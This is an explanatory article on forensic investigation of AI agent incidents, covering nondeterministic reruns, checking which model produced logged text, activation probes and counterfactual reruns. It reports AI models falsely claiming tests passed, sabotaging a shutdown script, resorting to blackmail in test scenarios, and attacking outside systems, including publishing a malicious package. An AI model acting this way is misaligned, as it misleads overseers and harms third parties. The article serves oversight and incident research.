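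The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and every later token is then generated from different text.

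Thinking Machines attributes differences between reruns to changes in the set of requests the server is handling. A server processes several customers' requests together, and its software divides up the additions differently depending on how many there are. The output can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which no customer's log records. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that the many processors on a chip finish their sums in an unpredictable order, because the calculations that produce a model's output give the same result whenever the server handles exactly the same set of requests.

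The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change also slows the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 on the first deterministic version and 42 on an improved one. Outputs are guaranteed to match only on the same hardware and software versions, so a log should include both, along with whether the server was running in deterministic mode. If it wasn't, a rerun that differs from the logged text is no evidence that anyone altered the log.

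### Checking which model wrote the text

A log may name a model that didn't produce the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions matched a reference version's tool-calling behaviour only 61% to 72% of the time. Companies have a motive to serve a compressed model, since it is cheaper to run.

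A checker with a trusted copy of the model can test the logged output without regenerating it. The checker feeds in the logged input and output together and reads the scores the model gives at each position. Because the model always works from the logged tokens, a rounding error at one position can't change the text that follows.

With the seed, the check is much stricter. Most current software picks a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total, and the seed fixes those random numbers. At each position the checker works out which token v should have won and compares it with the logged token c:

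```
gap = (score[v] + T × noise[v]) - (score[c] + T × noise[c])
```

Suppose the temperature T is 1, "pass" has a score of 4.0 and noise of 0.3, and "fail" has a score of 3.2 and noise of 1.5. The totals are 4.3 and 4.7, so "fail" should have been chosen. If the log contains "pass", the gap is 0.4. Rounding can account for an occasional small gap, but larger or more frequent gaps suggest that something else produced the text.

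In tests on three open-weight models, Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider had followed the specification. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens distinguished an honest provider almost perfectly from one that had compressed the model's weights to four bits per number. Detecting a provider that had compressed only the model's working memory of the conversation usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The final message of the invented session is about ten tokens long, far too short for such a test, so the checker would have to pool many outputs from the same provider.

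The method should also catch some forged logs. If someone changed "the tests failed" to "all tests pass" after the session, a rerun with the recorded seed would probably not reproduce the new words. But an operator who can choose the seed afterwards can try seeds until the model produces a convenient sentence. The recorder should therefore store a hash of the seed outside the company before the session starts.

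Many providers don't reveal the seed. Without it, the checker can still measure how likely the logged tokens are, on average, under the model, but Karvonen and colleagues estimate that detecting faults such as compression this way takes five to ten times as much text as the seeded test. This method is also easy to defeat. When they adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the genuine model's, detection fell almost to chance, while the seeded test still worked.

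A provider can also save a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers as it writes. *TOPLOC* (2025) needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 0.8 megabytes for a session of 100,000 tokens. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues dispute this for small changes. They say its fixed threshold misses compression, though the same fingerprints reveal it when the threshold is fitted to each model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model partly on strangers' computers, used TOPLOC to check the strangers' work up to 100 times faster than they had produced it. It could also check a random sample, since the strangers didn't know which batches it would pick.

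A fingerprint proves that the model processed the text but not that it generated it, which is a serious weakness in a session log. Anyone with the model can type "all tests pass", run the model over those words and save a valid fingerprint. Only the seeded test addresses this, and it needs a trusted copy of the weights. Customers of a closed model don't have one, so they would have to rely on the provider or on an outside checker given access by the provider.

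### Recovering internal activity

Anyone with the weights and the exact tokens can recompute a session's internal numbers instead of storing them. A model reads a finished text three to five times faster than it writes one, according to Karvonen and colleagues, because it can process many tokens at once when reading. The recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals, for the same reasons that outputs vary.

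To interpret the numbers, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for one kind of information. For the invented session, the researcher would collect the numbers h from thousands of other sessions in which tests had either run or failed to start, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

```
score = w · h + b
```

is high after a failure and low otherwise. If the probe gives a high score just before the model writes "all tests pass", information about the failure was probably still present at that point. The probe might have learned something shallower, such as whether the word "error" occurs in the input, so it needs testing on sessions where the word appears but the tests ran.

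Even a good probe doesn't show that the model used the information. To test that, the researcher can remove the part of h that lies along w and rerun the final step. If false reports become more common, the model was using the information. Removing an equally large part in a random direction checks whether any damage would have had the same effect. If removing the part along w changes nothing, the model may hold the same information in another form that the probe doesn't detect.

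To study the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic used a different tool, a second model that describes internal activity in plain sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the descriptions referred to the environment as real. For some later answers, the tool described Mythos 5 as "building a justification for continuing". Mythos 5 was writing an argument for continuing in those answers, so the tool may only have described the text. The descriptions can also contain invented details. Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence and says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, largely because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

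### Fifty reruns of a false report

Suppose the harness in the invented session adds a 3,000-token reminder of its rules after every tool result. When the model wrote its final report, the error from the test command was 3,000 tokens back, and the reviewer suspects that the model failed to account for it because of that distance. The reviewer reruns the fourth model call 50 times with the recorded input, using a new seed each time because a single seed with deterministic software would produce 50 identical outputs. In 18 of these runs, the model claims that the tests passed. The reviewer then moves the reminder ahead of the error, so that the error comes directly before the report, and the model makes that claim in two of 50 more runs.

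The model produces the original report in about 36% of attempts (between 24% and 50%, given the sample size), so the report was not a fluke. Moving the error lowered the rate by 32 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 46. If the order made no difference, a split as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur about once in 11,000 such experiments.

The reviewer can also use these rates to judge what caused the false report in the original run. About 36 of every 100 runs with the recorded order make the false claim, but only about four do when the error comes last. Moving the error to the end would therefore have prevented at least 32 of the 36 false claims, or 89%. The samples are small, so the true figure could be as low as 55%, and the argument assumes that the model and settings are the same as in the original run. Even so, the position of the error was probably a cause of the false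 report.

But moving the error closer also moved the reminder further away. If the reminder includes an instruction to keep reports short and positive, that instruction may have caused the false claim, without the model losing track of anything. A third set of 50, with neutral text of the same length in place of the reminder, would separate the two explanations. Distance would be the better explanation if the model still claimed a pass in about 18 of them, and the reminder's wording would be the better one if the number fell to two or three.

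The reruns also don't settle whether the model knew that its report was false, because a model inclined to hide failures might do so less often when the failure is the last thing it has read. This may not matter much to the engineer, since putting the error last would prevent most of the false reports either way, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the same model with other work.

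### Changing the instructions

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 study by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tested an explanation drawn from transcripts by changing the model's input. Palisade Research, a non-profit, had reported that some models sabotaged a script about to shut them down mid-task, and many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and thought it was mainly trying to finish its work under conflicting instructions. They added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, and the sabotage stopped.

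This is good evidence that the ambiguity mattered. It's weaker evidence against self-preservation, because a clear order might also overcome a mild tendency toward self-preservation. A test could separate the two explanations by keeping the instructions ambiguous and changing what the shutdown meant for the model. For example, the script could stop another program that the task needed. If the model sabotaged that script just as often, its own survival would be an unlikely motive.

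### Changing the evidence in the Mythos 5 transcript

In its July account of the break-ins, Anthropic relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It later changed its mind, in large part because of the reruns. Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the internet a simulation before it published its malicious package. If that belief explained the attack, evidence that the internet was real should have made an attack less likely.

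The investigators went back to just before the model committed to the plan, edited the preceding tool result to make the system look more obviously real, and reran the session from there. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model's behaviour hardly changed even though its stated belief did, which is hard to reconcile with the July explanation.

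Belief still mattered, though. When the investigators added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model may have been taking any remaining doubt as permission to continue, or it may have treated the blunt statement as an instruction to stop. The reruns don't distinguish between these explanations.

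Another set of reruns tested whether the model continued mainly because it had already started. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Turns between reminder and action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
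| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

As in the invented example, the same words had much less effect when they appeared slightly earlier in the session. If a harness states the limits of a task only at the start of a long session, that reminder may therefore have little effect later on.

### When the good outcome was luck

In a separate incident, Anthropic's research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When investigators reran the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. With a fictitious company name, it never did. The real name seems to have mattered, but the model would usually have carried on for longer, so the safeguard was less reliable than it looks from the transcript alone.

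The reruns don't show how much longer the model would have continued the attack, because they didn't measure how strongly its decisions were linked. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is more likely.

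The same experiment shows why a rerun needs a neutral comparison. When the investigators started the model's reasoning with a sentence saying that the situation was real, the model backed off every time. When they used a neutral sentence instead, it backed off in 14% of reruns, more than twice the rate with no inserted text. Inserting text may therefore have had an effect regardless of what the text said.

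An investigator may also write words the model would never have produced. Studies of individual reasoning steps avoid this by having the model write its own alternatives. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues cut a chain of thought just before a sentence, had the model write a different one many times, and compared the final answers. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have the most influence. A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), applied the method to scenarios in which models resort to blackmail. It found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the models did so, though a reviewer who had only read the transcripts might easily have quoted those sentences as the motive.

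All such reruns are limited by starting partway through a session, because the model's input includes its own earlier misbehaviour, which it may simply continue. Anthropic also had models classify most of the outputs and could not check every classification by hand. It has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, since a model that classifies too strictly in one condition will usually do so in the other.

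### Who gets to run the model

Outside investigators can't do any of this without the model. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least review the investigations in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these researchers to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

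The August investigation of that attack fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' transcripts but could not query the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't test their conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. One test would have been to give fresh copies of the model a full description of that program and see whether they still attacked.

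OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just broken into another company, but a rerun doesn't need the internet or working tools. One isolated machine that feeds the model recorded inputs and saves its replies would be enough for most of the experiments described here, and the developer could supervise each one. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own four incidents initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period in question.

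Reruns can show what triggers a behaviour in a finished model but not how the model came to have it. To investigate that, METR suggests training versions of a model with parts of the data removed and comparing how they behave. Only the developer can do this, and for a large model, training each version could cost far more than all the reruns together.
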